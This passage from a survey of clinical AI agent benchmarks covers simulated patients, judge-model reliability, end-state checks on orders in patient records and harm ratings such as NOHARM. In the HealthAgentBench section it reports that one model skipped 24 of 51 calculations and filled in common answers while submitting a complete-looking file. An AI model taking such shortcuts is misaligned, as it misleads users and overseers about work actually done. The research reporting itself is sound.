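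The main check on the physiology tested whether it was plausible. A physician reviewed 2,802 items from 78 scenarios and agreed with an automated checker on 92.5% of them. This should catch impossible readings, but it is much harder to tell whether a given patient's blood pressure would really have fallen 40 minutes after a given drug, because a wrong answer could also look plausible. For BodyInteract, one emergency physician reviewed the four scenarios before the study, and Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence rests on a model of how illness develops.

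Building a simulator from patient data helps but is not enough. *Towards Effective Patient Simulators* compares several older programs, including a diabetes simulator based on a study of 32 people and a sepsis simulator trained on about 40,000 records. The sepsis simulator is known to overfit, meaning it reproduces its training records better than it predicts new patients.

Researchers could test a simulator on records it has never seen by giving each simulated patient the treatment the real one received and comparing the outcomes. But those records show only the outcomes of treatments that doctors chose, so a simulator could pass and still be wrong about the alternatives. A completed randomized trial would be a better test, because chance decided who got which treatment. If the simulator reproduced the difference in outcomes between the trial's two arms, researchers would have good reason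 to trust it on those two treatments, at least for the average patient.

Even that would not cover agent A's mistake, because researchers could not ethically run a trial that gave heparin to people who had this reaction six weeks earlier. The simulated harm would have to be estimated from case reports and expert judgment.

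## How far simulated patients and automated judges can be trusted

An agent's score depends on the simulated patient that answers its questions and, in many benchmarks, on a judge model that marks its answers. Both make mistakes, and a reader who sees only the final score can't separate those mistakes from the agent's own.

### A test the real team never ordered

Suppose agent B had asked for a blood test for heparin antibodies before choosing a drug. The request would be sensible, but the case file has no result because the treating team never ordered that test.

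If the simulator replies "not available", the agent learns that the real doctors did not order that test, which for some tests is a strong clue. EDBench-CP, the benchmark of emergency chest-pain visits, replays only what the real team did. Only 18% of its visits include a CT angiogram of the chest, and doctors rarely diagnose an embolism without one, so learning that there was no scan makes an embolism much less likely. A doctor at the bedside does not have this clue. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the reply reveals what the team left out.

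The simulator could invent a result instead, but more than half of patients like this man would still have the antibodies at six weeks, so an invented result is not much better than a coin toss. A negative result would make agent A's heparin look far less dangerous than a positive one would.

SDBench moved from the first approach to the second after its pilot studies. Nori and colleagues then had a panel of physicians review 508 of the simulator's replies, some with real findings and some with invented ones. The physicians looked for clues to the diagnosis, results the agent had not requested, interpretations, and decisive findings released too early. They flagged eight replies and, after discussing them as a group, judged that none had leaked the diagnosis.

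The review found no leaks in 508 replies, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6% per reply. The physicians who took SDBench made about 14 requests per case, so at that rate leaks would affect roughly 8% of cases.

SDBench's simulator has the final diagnosis in its file, so its invented results might all lean slightly toward the right answer, which would be hard to spot in single replies. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) found that knowing the diagnosis did not make simulated results more diagnostic overall. The effect on agents was less clear. A smaller agent did equally well whether or not the simulator knew the diagnosis, but it made little use of laboratory results. On 175 cases of diseases that doctors usually identify from blood tests, a larger agent was 4 percentage points more accurate when the simulator knew the diagnosis. The researchers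 added that analysis after the main test, so the finding is tentative and needs further investigation.

EDBench-CP avoids invented results, but it charges the agent full price for requests that return nothing. Such requests made up 11% of the total for Qwen3.8-27B and 60% for Hulu-Med-30A3. When Wu and colleagues waived these charges, seven of the ten models changed places in the cost ranking. Hulu-Med-30A3 went from ninth cheapest to third, and Llama-4-Scout went from third to last. Some of these requests were pointless repeats, but others may have been reasonable tests that the hospital didn't run. A real hospital would also charge for those tests, but it would return a result.

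A benchmark could depend less on any one invented result by running the case twice, once with a positive antibody test and once with a negative one. If the agent's score changes, the benchmark should accept both decisions or leave the case out.

### Simulated patients

Most checks on simulated patients ask whether their replies match the case file. In *TeleMedBench* (2026), the replies' average factual accuracy ranged from 97.9% to 99.5% across three judge models. Two senior physicians who read 32 consultations for *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) found the patient's replies plausible and consistent with the record. The replies can also pass for human. In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and Huang, 2026), people identified replies from a GPT-4o patient less often than they would have by guessing.

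Comparisons of simulated patients with real ones are rarer because privacy rules make real patients' conversations hard to obtain. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) therefore uses actors instead.

A simulated patient can pass all these checks and still make the agent's job too easy. A real patient may forget a drug's name or see no connection between a hospital stay six weeks ago and today's chest pain. A language model with the whole case in its instructions can state such facts clearly as soon as the agent asks a related question. For *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared two simulated patients in 41 exchanges. In 46% of exchanges they preferred the patient that described symptoms less specifically, and in 24% they preferred the other, although they often disagreed.

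A simulated patient that volunteers too much would help agent A. If the patient mentioned the heparin reaction when asked about symptoms, agent A could avoid heparin without opening the old records, and its score would not reflect its dangerous habit of skipping them.

Evidence from outside medicine suggests that this problem is common. In *UserProxyBench* (2026), revealing information too early was the most frequent fault of simulated users, but it barely changed the agent's success rate and so was hard to detect from the score. However, the same GPT-5.5 agent's average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 depending on which model played the user. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), also not a medical study, found that simulated users were more polite than people and asked more questions.

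One remedy is to write the patient's lines in advance. *MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) generates them with a model trained on real users' messages to chatbots. A second program then picks the line that fits the agent's question. Researchers can review the lines before any agent sees them.

### Difficult patients

In *MedDialBench*, Luo, Jiang and Wu (2026) deliberately made the simulated patient difficult. They ran five agents on 85 cases, once with a cooperative patient and once with each of 16 variations, for a total of 7,225 conversations. The agents could ask questions for up to 20 turns but had no test results or records. The table gives the five agents' average accuracy for some of the variations.

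| Patient's behavior | Correct diagnoses | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 78.8% | |
| Speaks incoherently | 81.2% | +2.4 |
| Dominates the conversation | 70.6% | −8.2 |
| Withholds facts | 68.9% | −9.9 |
| Denies findings | 68.5% | −10.3 |
| Fabricates | 56.5% | −22.4 |
| Withholds facts and fabricates | 40.2% | −38.6 |

Fabrication, which included inventing symptoms and exaggerating real ones, was the only patient behavior that, on its own, significantly lowered accuracy for all five agents. Coverage fell by only about six percentage points, so the agents still obtained most of the true facts but were misled by false ones. Incoherent patients did not lower accuracy, probably because they talked at length and revealed about as many facts as cooperative ones. Real patients who struggle to explain themselves may also say less, a combination Luo and colleagues did not test.

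Combining fabrication with another behavior lowered accuracy more than the two separate effects would predict, but combinations without fabrication showed no such extra loss. Accuracy was 40% when patients both withheld and fabricated information, compared with about 49% if the two effects had been independent. One patient had vertigo brought on by moving his head. All five agents diagnosed it when he only withheld information or only fabricated it. When he did both, four diagnosed a transient ischemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain.

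In another case, the simulated patient had a dangerous reaction to an antipsychotic drug but invented a headache and neck pain, which suggested meningitis. Claude Opus 4.6 recovered by asking about medications, finding the drug and making the right diagnosis. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not ask about medications.

It is hard to judge the agents from these results. No physicians took the same test, so nobody knows how many the invented symptoms would have fooled. A doctor could also check a suspicious story against a scan or an old record, as agent B did. The size of the effect also depends on which model plays the patient. In a pilot with every behavior switched on, Claude Opus 4.5 carried out all nine scripted behaviors, while GPT-5.1 carried out two and was otherwise cooperative. If Luo and colleagues had used GPT-5.1 as the patient, the agents would probably have looked much more robust.

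### Real people

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested language models with people instead of simulated patients. They randomly assigned 1,298 adults in Britain to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios and imagined being the patient. They then chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Doctors had agreed on the right answers beforehand.

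| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Simulated people using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People using the models chose the right level of care no more often than the control group, and they named a relevant condition less often.

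The study scored the person's final answer, so the low figures for people do not mean that the models usually gave bad advice. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, about 26 points below what they scored alone. The score fell by more than 30 further points after the conversation, when people failed to carry a correct suggestion into their answer. The loss during the conversation matters more for a clinical benchmark, because there the agent gives the diagnosis itself. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important information, and more symptoms came out later in only seven of those.

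Simulated people did almost twice as well as real people at naming a condition. Lowering their scores by a fixed proportion would not correct for this, because the two groups' results across scenarios were weakly related for the level of care and unrelated for naming conditions. A score from a simulated patient can therefore show which agent does better with that simulator, but it poorly predicts accuracy with real people.

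The models date from 2024 and acted as general assistants rather than as doctors taking a history. A newer agent instructed to interview the patient would probably lose less information, but only a test with people could show how much less.

### Judge models and clinicians

To check a judge model, researchers have clinicians mark the same answers and compare the results. The simplest measure is the share of identical marks. Cohen's kappa, used to validate SDBench's judge, also corrects for agreement expected by chance. A correlation measures only whether the two sets of marks rise and fall together, so a judge that always marked exactly one point too low would still have a perfect correlation with the clinicians.

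EDBench-CP shows why one statistic is not enough. An emergency physician marked 400 diagnoses from one agent, and Wu and colleagues then revised the marking scale to bring their automated judge closer to the physician's marks.

| Measure | Physician | Judge before revision | Judge after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mark as the physician | | 33.8% | 50.0% |
| Two or more points away | | 13.5% | 20.3% |
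| Correlation with the physician | | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Dangerous-miss rate | 29.5% | 28.1% | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses counted as correct | 58.5% | 46.0% | 54.8% |

The revised judge matched the physician's mark more often, but large disagreements also became more common. Measured accuracy rose by almost nine points under the revised judge, even though the agent's answers had not changed. The dangerous-miss rate moved much less, so it is safer to compare across studies. Agreement on new answers may be lower than in the table, because the researchers tuned and tested the judge on the same 400 diagnoses and used only one physician.

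A judge's agreement with clinicians should also be compared with how well clinicians agree with each other, which serves as a ceiling. For *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two clinicians read 95 simulated emergency conversations and decided whether the agent had given in to the patient. Their kappa with each other was 0.94, and their kappas with a panel of three judge models were 0.94 and 0.96. In *DischargeSim* (2025), a nurse and a physician chose the better of two discharge conversations. Their kappa with each other was 0.72, and the judge model's kappa with them was 0.59.

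A judge model can agree with physicians as well as they agree with each other and still be unreliable if the physicians themselves agree little. In *DischargeBench* (2026), judge models' ratings of conversation quality had a correlation of only about 0.28 with physicians' ratings, which was comparable to the physicians' agreement with each other. The most likely explanation is that neither group was measuring quality consistently. In *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026), human raters barely agreed on how natural or coherent a conversation was. A judge model did better with an exam checklist, where its agreement with people was 0.41 out of 1 across all exam stations and 0.85 on those that involved only a patient.

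Automated judges thus seem most reliable on narrow questions. A judge can probably identify whether agent A's plan includes heparin, but whether the whole plan suits the patient is a broader question, closer to the ratings on which even clinicians disagree. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five judge models where the best matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria, and it recommends checking a judge separately on each criterion. The level of human agreement used as the upper limit for judges is also uncertain, because it usually comes from only a few raters. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, reviewed 71 health care studies and found that panels generally had five members or fewer.

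*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, lists two biases that could change a ranking: judges may favor longer answers and answers from related models. The evidence on length is mixed. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites one general-purpose study that found judges favored longer answers and their own answers, and another that found no length bias.

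There is little sign of family bias in the clinical benchmarks here, but they were not designed to detect it. SDBench's judge shared a model with the system it marked, yet physicians mostly found it too strict. Luo and colleagues used a Qwen judge, and the Qwen agent came last with cooperative patients. A direct test would use clinicians' marks as a baseline:

family bias = (judge's mark − clinicians' mark, for related models) − (judge's mark − clinicians' mark, for other models)

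If a judge marks related models 0.3 points above the clinicians and other models 0.1 points above, its family bias is 0.2 points.

Fixed rules avoid these biases. Lu and colleagues use them for most of CLINENV's decision scores, but these rules also give heparin and fondaparinux the same credit.

### Repeated runs

A language model can give different answers to the same case, so one run may be lucky or unlucky. Averaging several runs helps, but the average doesn't show whether the agent is consistent. A stricter measure is the chance of success on every one of k attempts:

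success on all k attempts = the average, over all cases, of pᵏ

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a single attempt at that case, assuming the attempts are independent. Suppose two agents both average 80%. The first has an 80% chance on every case, so its chance of succeeding five times in a row on a case is 0.8⁵, or 33%. The second always succeeds on 80% of the cases and always fails on the rest, so its average chance of five successes in a row is still 80%. The second agent's failures are easier to find and guard against because they always occur on the same cases.

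For a safety step, the difference can be large. An agent that opened the old records in 90% of runs would have only a 35% chance of opening them in ten runs out of ten. With ten patients like the invented man, it would have a 65% chance of missing the warning for at least one.

In a clinical example from Bean and colleagues, simulated users faced each scenario ten times with each of three models, making 30 combinations of scenario and model. In 26 of these, they chose the right level of care either every time or never. They chose correctly in 57.3% of all attempts, so they must have succeeded on all ten attempts in 14 to 16 combinations, or about half.

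That consistency came partly from the simulated users, whose results varied less than those of real people. In the human study, two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Rerunning a case with the same simulated patient may miss this kind of failure, so a benchmark should also vary how the patient describes the problem.

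### Cases the model may have seen

A model trained on a published case may recall the diagnosis instead of working it out. In an interactive test, it might also recall which scan to order, and so spend less on tests as well as score higher on accuracy.

SDBench's held-out set of 56 recent cases is a partial safeguard against memorization. Nori and colleagues ran nothing on those cases until they had settled their methods, and most of the cases appeared after the models' training data ended. MAI-DxO performed about as well on them as on the 248 older cases, so memory is unlikely to explain most of its score. But with only 56 cases, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about ten points, so a moderate advantage from memory could go undetected. The safeguard may also fail for newer models such as GPT-5.5, because the held-out cases date from 2024 and 2025 and could be in their training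 data.

SDBench has a setting that could test for memorization more directly, in which the agent must diagnose from the opening summary alone. The summary is only two or three sentences long, which is seldom enough to identify a rare disease, so an agent that correctly diagnosed old cases much more often than new ones would probably be remembering them.

New cases are a stronger remedy. Bean and colleagues wrote their ten scenarios for the study, so none could have been in the models' training data. Writing new cases is expensive for a benchmark that needs hundreds, and each set stays new only until the researchers publish it.

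The case itself can also contain the answer. EDBench-CP takes each patient's history from a discharge summary, which a doctor wrote after the diagnosis was known. Wu and colleagues had a language model rewrite the histories as they would have read when the patient arrived. It removed test results from 8,356 of the 9,302 visits and diagnoses from 4,754. Occasionally the model's output stated that everything had been removed when the revealing sentence was still there, so the researchers added a rule-based program to check every history.

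## Checking the orders an agent places in a patient record

A benchmark does not need a judge model when the right outcome is a specific entry in a patient's record. Hospitals keep these records in electronic health record systems, which staff use to read test results, order drugs and write notes. Many of these systems support FHIR, a standard set of requests that other programs can use to search a record or add an entry to it.

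An end-state check automatically tests whether the record holds the right entries after the agent has acted. For the man with the embolism, it might test for an active anticoagulant order.

### A potassium task from start to finish

MedAgentBench, which researchers at Stanford released in 2025, was the first benchmark to test agents on clinical tasks in a FHIR record. Physicians wrote its 300 tasks, which come in ten types and concern 100 patients. Chen, Postelnik and colleagues, in *MedAgentBench v2*, reproduce one about potassium. The agent has to find a patient's latest potassium level, order replacement potassium if the level is low, and pair that order with a blood test at 8 a.m. the next day. The agent also gets the codes for the drug and the test, and a dosing rule:

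dose = 10 mEq × (3.5 − potassium level) ÷ 0.1

A milliequivalent, or mEq, is the usual unit for potassium doses. If the latest level is 3.2, the task should go like this:

1. The agent searches the patient's results for potassium, and the server returns them with their dates.
2. The agent picks the latest result and calculates a dose of 30 mEq.
3. It sends a medication order with the patient's number, the drug code and the dose.
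4. It sends an order for a potassium test at 8 a.m. tomorrow and reports that it has finished.
5. A checking program looks up the same potassium level, works out what the orders should contain and compares them with the agent's.

The agent passes only if both orders are right. It fails if it orders 20 mEq, or if it orders the right dose for the wrong patient. If the level had been 4.1, the agent should have placed no orders.

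Chen and colleagues found that their agent sometimes ordered the follow-up test even when the patient's potassium was normal. They point out that a person could misread "pair this order" in the same way, so some failures may come from the wording of the task.

### Learning the task and learning the test

The best of the 12 models in the original study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, completed 69.67% of the tasks. Chen and colleagues reached 91% with GPT-4.1 by giving it a calculator, ready-made tools for searching and ordering, and instructions to plan before acting. They then had the agent compare a sample of its wrong answers with the expected ones and write itself a rule for next time from each, which raised the score to 98%.

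Part of that last gain came from the agent learning how the checker scores an ambiguous case. One task is to order a new HbA1c test, which measures average blood sugar, if the last one is more than a year old. The instructions don't cover patients with no result on file. The checker requires an order for these patients, and the agent learned to place one. Ordering the test is a sensible reading of the instructions, but so is doing nothing, and a different hospital might prefer that.

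The researchers also added 300 new tasks, 30 versions each of ten types. The agent completed 88.67% of them. One misunderstanding can make the agent fail up to 30 tasks, or ten percentage points, so the score is less precise than it would be with 300 unrelated tasks.

In one of the new task types, the agent had to find duplicate heparin orders and stop the older one. It failed to send an order for the same drug with a status such as "canceled", which is the way to stop a drug in FHIR. In another, it had to stop drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm. It canceled one order for ondansetron, an anti-nausea drug, but missed a second order that named the drug only in free text. The checker correctly failed the agent both times. But it was too strict in a task that asked for two average heart rates. For patients with no readings, the checker required −1 twice and the agent answered it only once,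 so a correct finding was marked as a failure.

### Orders written down but never placed

Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026) point out that the original MedAgentBench assesses what the agent meant to order but does not verify that the record changed. Their benchmark, *PhysicianBench*, does verify that change. They adapted its 100 tasks from real cases in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for written advice. The agent has to search the record, decide what to do, place the orders and write a note, which takes 27 tool calls on average.

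Each task has six or seven checkpoints. To check an order, a program queries the server and looks for, for example, a prescription with the right drug, dose and frequency. Judge models grade much of the reasoning and the notes, so the program's check determines only part of the score.

Checking the orders catches a mistake that a reader of the notes would miss. When GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed an order checkpoint, they had usually written the correct action in the note but never placed the order. For example, Claude's plan for a woman whose adrenal glands made too little hormone included an urgent referral to a cardiologist, but Claude never created the referral. A judge model that read only the plan could have given Claude credit for it.

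GPT-5.5 did best, completing 46.3% of the tasks, and it completed the same 28% in all three runs. A task counts as complete only if every part is right, so an agent can do much of the work correctly and still score low.

### The same tasks with a mouse and keyboard

*MedUIGym* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) reports newer scores. Its agents work from screenshots and use a mouse and keyboard, as hospital staff do, and the checker looks for the orders in the patient's chart. The table compares these scores with the earlier ones. GPT-6.1 Terra ran on only a tenth of the tasks because of its cost.

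| Agent | Interface | MedAgentBench | New tasks in v2 | PhysicianBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | FHIR requests | 69.7% | | |
| GPT-4.1, without learned rules | FHIR tools | 91.0% | 88.7% | |
| GPT-5.5 | FHIR tools | | | 46.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Screen | 100% | 86.7% | 10% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, high effort | Screen | 81.7% | 60.0% | 3.0% |

GPT-6.1 Terra passed all 30 tasks, but with a sample that small, its true failure rate could still be almost 10%. Chen and colleagues argue that agents need to be more than 95% accurate to keep patients safe, so this result doesn't show that the model is accurate enough. On PhysicianBench, it scored 10%, passing one of ten tasks.

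Even so, working through the screen probably makes the longer tasks harder. Kimi K2.6 completed 17% of PhysicianBench with FHIR tools, while the newer Kimi K3 completed at most 3% with a mouse and keyboard. But on a sample of the original MedAgentBench tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash did better through the screen, completing 80.0% compared with 53.3% with FHIR tools. A hospital that wants to know how an agent will do with its own software therefore needs a test on a similar interface.

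### MIRA's prescriptions

MIRA handles an emergency visit from the first question to admission. It questions a simulated patient, orders tests, prescribes drugs and schedules procedures in a sealed-off record system. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* reports that MIRA, developed by researchers at TU Dresden, Heidelberg University and other institutions, can choose from more than 85,000 options across eleven tools. According to Nature Asia, its average diagnostic accuracy on more than 500 real emergency cases was 87.8%, compared with 78.1% for a panel of physicians.

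*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Kather, 2026) evaluates MIRA on 574 cases from MIMIC-IV. The cases cover eight diagnoses, a much narrower range than in SDBench, and 90 of them are pulmonary embolisms. When MIRA orders a test that the hospital never ran, it gets "N/A" or a message that the test could not be done.

Kather's team scored MIRA's medication entries against the record only for drugs that patients already took at home. The choice of new drugs in hospital varies between institutions and over time, a problem that also affects CLINENV's treatment scores. MIRA had to learn the home drugs from the simulated patient and enter each one with its dose, timing, frequency and route. A language model standardized the entries before the comparison.

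MIRA entered 95.2% of the listed drugs, and 88.0% matched the record in every detail. In Kather's example, most mismatches arose because the hospital's list left out a dose or frequency and MIRA filled one in, so the other 12% were not necessarily mistakes. Two groups of physicians entered only 12.5% and 18.1% of the drugs, even with full credit for writing "continue home medications". Kather attributes the physicians' low rates to emergency department doctors often leaving the full list for later or for someone else, and does not take them as evidence that MIRA is better than the physicians.

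To assess new treatments, the team compared MIRA's procedures with the recorded ones, used a judge model to check whether its decisions followed guidelines, and had physicians review its prescriptions for safety. The physicians found no clear errors among the drugs MIRA started for symptoms and other acute problems, but they judged some orders unnecessary, mainly antibiotics for four patients with a pulmonary embolism. Odabashian also reports in *MIRA AI Agent in Clinical Care and Hospital Decision Making* that the evaluated cases contained no high-severity drug interactions and no dosing errors related to kidney function.

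Duplicates were more common, making up about 4.6% of MIRA's medications, compared with 6.8% for board-certified physicians and 0.7% for a group with mixed experience. MIRA entered far more drugs per patient than either group, so it may have produced the most duplicates in total.

One flagged case resembles the invented man's. MIRA ordered warfarin and enoxaparin, a form of heparin, for a patient with a pulmonary embolism. Doctors often start the two together because warfarin takes days to work, but MIRA did not specify that the enoxaparin should stop after five to seven days. An end-state check that looked for both drugs would have passed the order. The physician who reviewed it thought the safety instructions were insufficient, although Kather notes that doctors would normally settle this during a routine review on the ward.

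TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026) reports these results from retrospective simulations. No patient received a drug on MIRA's orders, so the safety findings are based on the reviewers' judgment.

### Scoring a finished file

*HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an environment from Microsoft Research, applies automatic checks to work other than placing orders. It has 75 tasks in nine categories. The agent gets raw scans, tissue slides or database tables and submits a file, which a separate program marks as pass or fail. Each category has its own rule for passing.

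| Task | What the agent must do to pass |
|---|---|
| Identify abnormalities on a chest CT scan | Get every label right |
| Answer questions about MRI scans of the knee | Get all six answers right |
| Correct a chest X-ray report | Satisfy at least three of five judge-model votes that no significant error remains |
| Find planted errors in a hospital database | Find all the required errors, with at least 10% of flagged rows being real errors |
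| Predict new diagnoses | Match or beat a standard prediction program |

Requiring every answer to be right makes guessing much less effective. Someone who guessed on six yes-or-no questions would have only a 1 in 64 chance of getting them all right. But the rule gives no credit when only some answers are right, so the researchers report partial scores separately.

With one attempt per task, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 57.3% of the 75 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each passed 50.7%. The five-task lead could be due to chance. Tasks involving scans were the hardest, and no model passed more than three of the ten CT tasks or two of the ten MRI tasks.

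The exact rules caught at least one shortcut. In a task with 51 clinical calculations, the older Claude Opus 5 skipped 24 and filled in the most common answers from the training examples instead. It got 27 right and failed the task. Its file was complete, so a reader who did not redo the calculations might have accepted it.

The rule for planted errors is much looser, because an agent can pass even if nine out of ten of the rows it flags contain no error. This may be acceptable if a person reviews the list, but an agent that could edit the database might change all of those correct rows.

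### What a correct record can hide

An end-state check gives the same result for the same record, however persuasive the agent's explanation is. But someone has to choose the check's rules, and agents A and B score very differently under different rules.

| Rule for the final record | Agent A: heparin | Agent B: fondaparinux |
|---|---|---|
| It has an active order for an anticoagulant | Pass | Pass |
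| It has an active order for an anticoagulant, and none for a drug that the patient has reacted to | Fail | Pass |
| It has an active order for argatroban | Fail | Fail |

The second rule is the best of the three, but it works only if the program can find the reaction. This man's reaction is recorded in the text of an old discharge summary, so a program that searched only a coded allergy list would miss it and pass agent A, much as Chen and colleagues' agent missed the ondansetron order in free text. The benchmark's designers could avoid this by giving the program its own list of drugs that are unsafe for the patient.

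The checker needs to look at old entries as well as new ones. PhysicianBench's order checks count only entries the agent created. This stops an agent from getting credit for an existing prescription, but a check limited to new entries can't detect that a new drug duplicates or conflicts with an old one.

Even an order that follows the instructions exactly can be unwise. If the patient in the potassium task had failing kidneys, which clear potassium slowly, the standard dose could raise his potassium to a dangerous level. An agent would still pass by placing the order and fail by stopping to consult a doctor.

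Another problem is damage elsewhere in the record. Agent B could order fondaparinux and accidentally cancel the man's blood pressure tablets, and a check that looked only for an anticoagulant would still pass it. A benchmark could detect this by saving a copy of the record at the start and comparing the two versions:

unexpected changes = (all changes to the record) − (changes the task required)

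Agent B would have one unexpected change. This comparison would be easy to run in PhysicianBench and MedUIGym because both start every task with a fresh copy of the record. Some unexpected changes are good care, as are some orders that a rubric doesn't list. A benchmark could therefore fail an agent for any unexplained change to an existing order and have a clinician review the additions.

Finally, the last state of the record doesn't show the steps the agent took to reach it. Qiao and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Terra review 601 of GLM-5.3-Flash's trajectories, and it found interface errors in 156. The most common was acting on the wrong control or record. GLM-5.3-Flash still got full credit on 53 of those 156 tasks. In one, the error was harmless. The agent clicked on the notes field while trying to save an order for a vaccine booster, then found the right button.

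A similar recovery could be dangerous for the invented man. Suppose agent A ordered heparin, opened the old discharge summary 20 minutes later, canceled the order and chose fondaparinux. The final record would be correct, but a nurse might already have given the first dose. To detect this, the checker would have to search the record's history and test every order that was ever active, including those later canceled.

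## Measuring harm when an agent acts on a plan

Harm ratings measure how badly an agent's action could hurt the patient. The record's history can show that agent A ordered heparin, but not how much harm the drug could do. The ratings matter more when an agent can act on its plan, because there may be no doctor to catch an error before it affects the patient.

### Being wrong and being dangerous

An agent can make a mistake that doesn't endanger the patient. For example, placing a clot in the left lung instead of the right doesn't change the treatment. Under the marking instructions in *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026), an answer counts as harmful only if it recommends something unsafe, leaves out a clearly necessary step, or gives a wrong diagnosis that would lead a doctor to harmful treatment.

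Leaving out a needed step is an error of omission, and taking a harmful or wrong one is an error of commission. Four properties determine how dangerous either error is:

- Severity is how badly the patient would be hurt if the harm occurred.
- Likelihood is the chance that the error causes that harm.
- Reversibility is whether someone can undo the step or its effects.
- Time-criticality is how soon someone must correct the error to prevent the harm.

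The table applies them to four errors an agent could make with the invented man.

| Error | Type | Possible harm | Reversible? | Time to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives heparin | Commission | Death | Only until the first dose | Minutes to hours |
| Gives no anticoagulant | Omission | Death from another clot | Yes, until another clot travels | Hours |
| Orders a needless genetic test | Commission | An extra blood sample | Yes, until someone draws the blood | No urgency |
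| Names the wrong lung | Commission | Little or none | Yes | No urgency |

Severity and likelihood are often combined:

expected harm = likelihood × severity

If the man's reaction to heparin had happened several years ago instead of six weeks ago, the worst outcome would be the same but much less likely, so the expected harm would be lower. But very different risks can have the same expected harm. If death counts as 1,000 and a rash as 1, a 1 in 1,000 chance of death scores the same as a certain rash, so a benchmark should report severe harm separately.

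### How NOHARM rates management options

In NOHARM, doctors rated the harm of thousands of possible management steps (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., *First, do NOHARM*, 2025). Its 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, come from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes a question about a patient and a specialist answers after reading the chart. The researchers changed details that could identify a patient and added information where the specialists thought a case needed it.

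Eight language models proposed good and bad steps for each case, and the researchers merged similar ones into 4,249 options. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, then rated each option from 1 to 9. A rating of 7, 8 or 9 means the agent should recommend the step, and that leaving it out could cause mild, moderate or severe harm, respectively. A rating of 3, 2 or 1 means the agent should not recommend it, and that doing so could cause mild, moderate or severe harm, respectively. Options rated 4 to 6 are uncertain. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it as severe.

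A language model matches the agent's written plan to these options. In the 2026 version, the main score is an F1 in which mild, moderate and severe errors have weights of 1, 8 and 24:

precision = (weight of appropriate steps recommended) ÷ (weight of all rated steps recommended)

recall = (weight of appropriate steps recommended) ÷ (weight of all appropriate steps)

Suppose physicians gave a 9 to both the CT angiogram and an anticoagulant other than heparin, an 8 to checking for earlier drug reactions, and a 1 to heparin. Agent A recommended the scan and heparin, so its precision is 24/48, its recall is 24/56 and its F1 is 46%. Agent B's F1 is 100%. An agent that ordered the scan but gave no drug would have an F1 of 60%.

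Wu and colleagues chose the weights because small changes to them barely affected the ranking of models, so the weights do not mean that severe harm is 24 times as bad as mild harm. The list of options includes only what the eight models proposed, so a dangerous step outside it would not lower the score.

### How often the advice could cause severe harm

In the first version, from December 2025, the researchers tested 31 models. The worst made at least one severe error in 22.2% of cases, and the best in about 9%. Recommending nothing would have risked severe harm in about 29% of cases, so every model was safer than no advice.

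*No-Harm-Jury* (2026) summarizes the later version, which covers 20 models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. The highest rate of severe harm was 24.6% of cases. These rates measure the harm that could result if someone followed the advice exactly and did nothing else, not how often patients were hurt.

Omissions made up 76.6% of severe errors in the first version and more than 80% in the later one. The share is high partly because of the list of options. In the first version, omissions made up 63.9% of severe errors even for a program that chose options at random, so the models' own tendency to leave things out added only about 13 percentage points. The automated grader also often scored a step as missing when the plan implied it without stating it.

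Longer plans were not clearly safer. Models averaged from 5.1 to 14.4 steps per case, and this average had almost no relationship with the number of harmful errors (a correlation of −0.17). Listing more steps doesn't seem to reduce omissions unless they are the right steps.

NOHARM's safety score correlated only moderately with GPQA-Diamond (0.61), a set of difficult science questions, and LMArena (0.64), where people vote for the better of two answers. Squaring these figures shows that each benchmark accounts for about 40% of the variation in safety. MedQA, which uses medical licensing questions, had no significant correlation with safety, so a hospital could not have relied on MedQA scores to pick the safest model.

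Averages can also hide a dangerous weakness. *IatroBench* (2026) gives each scenario a separate score for harm from omissions, from 0 to 4. GPT-5.2 scored 0 in several scenarios but 4 in one where five other models scored 1 or 2. Some of these scores come from a single response, so they may not show a stable pattern.

Physicians' ratings are expensive, and NOHARM needed 12,747 of them. *No-Harm-Jury* replaces physicians with a panel of language models that rate several kinds of harm. Such a panel would make it practical to rate every step in a long trajectory, but the models could all miss the same danger if they share a gap in medical knowledge.

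### What several turns add

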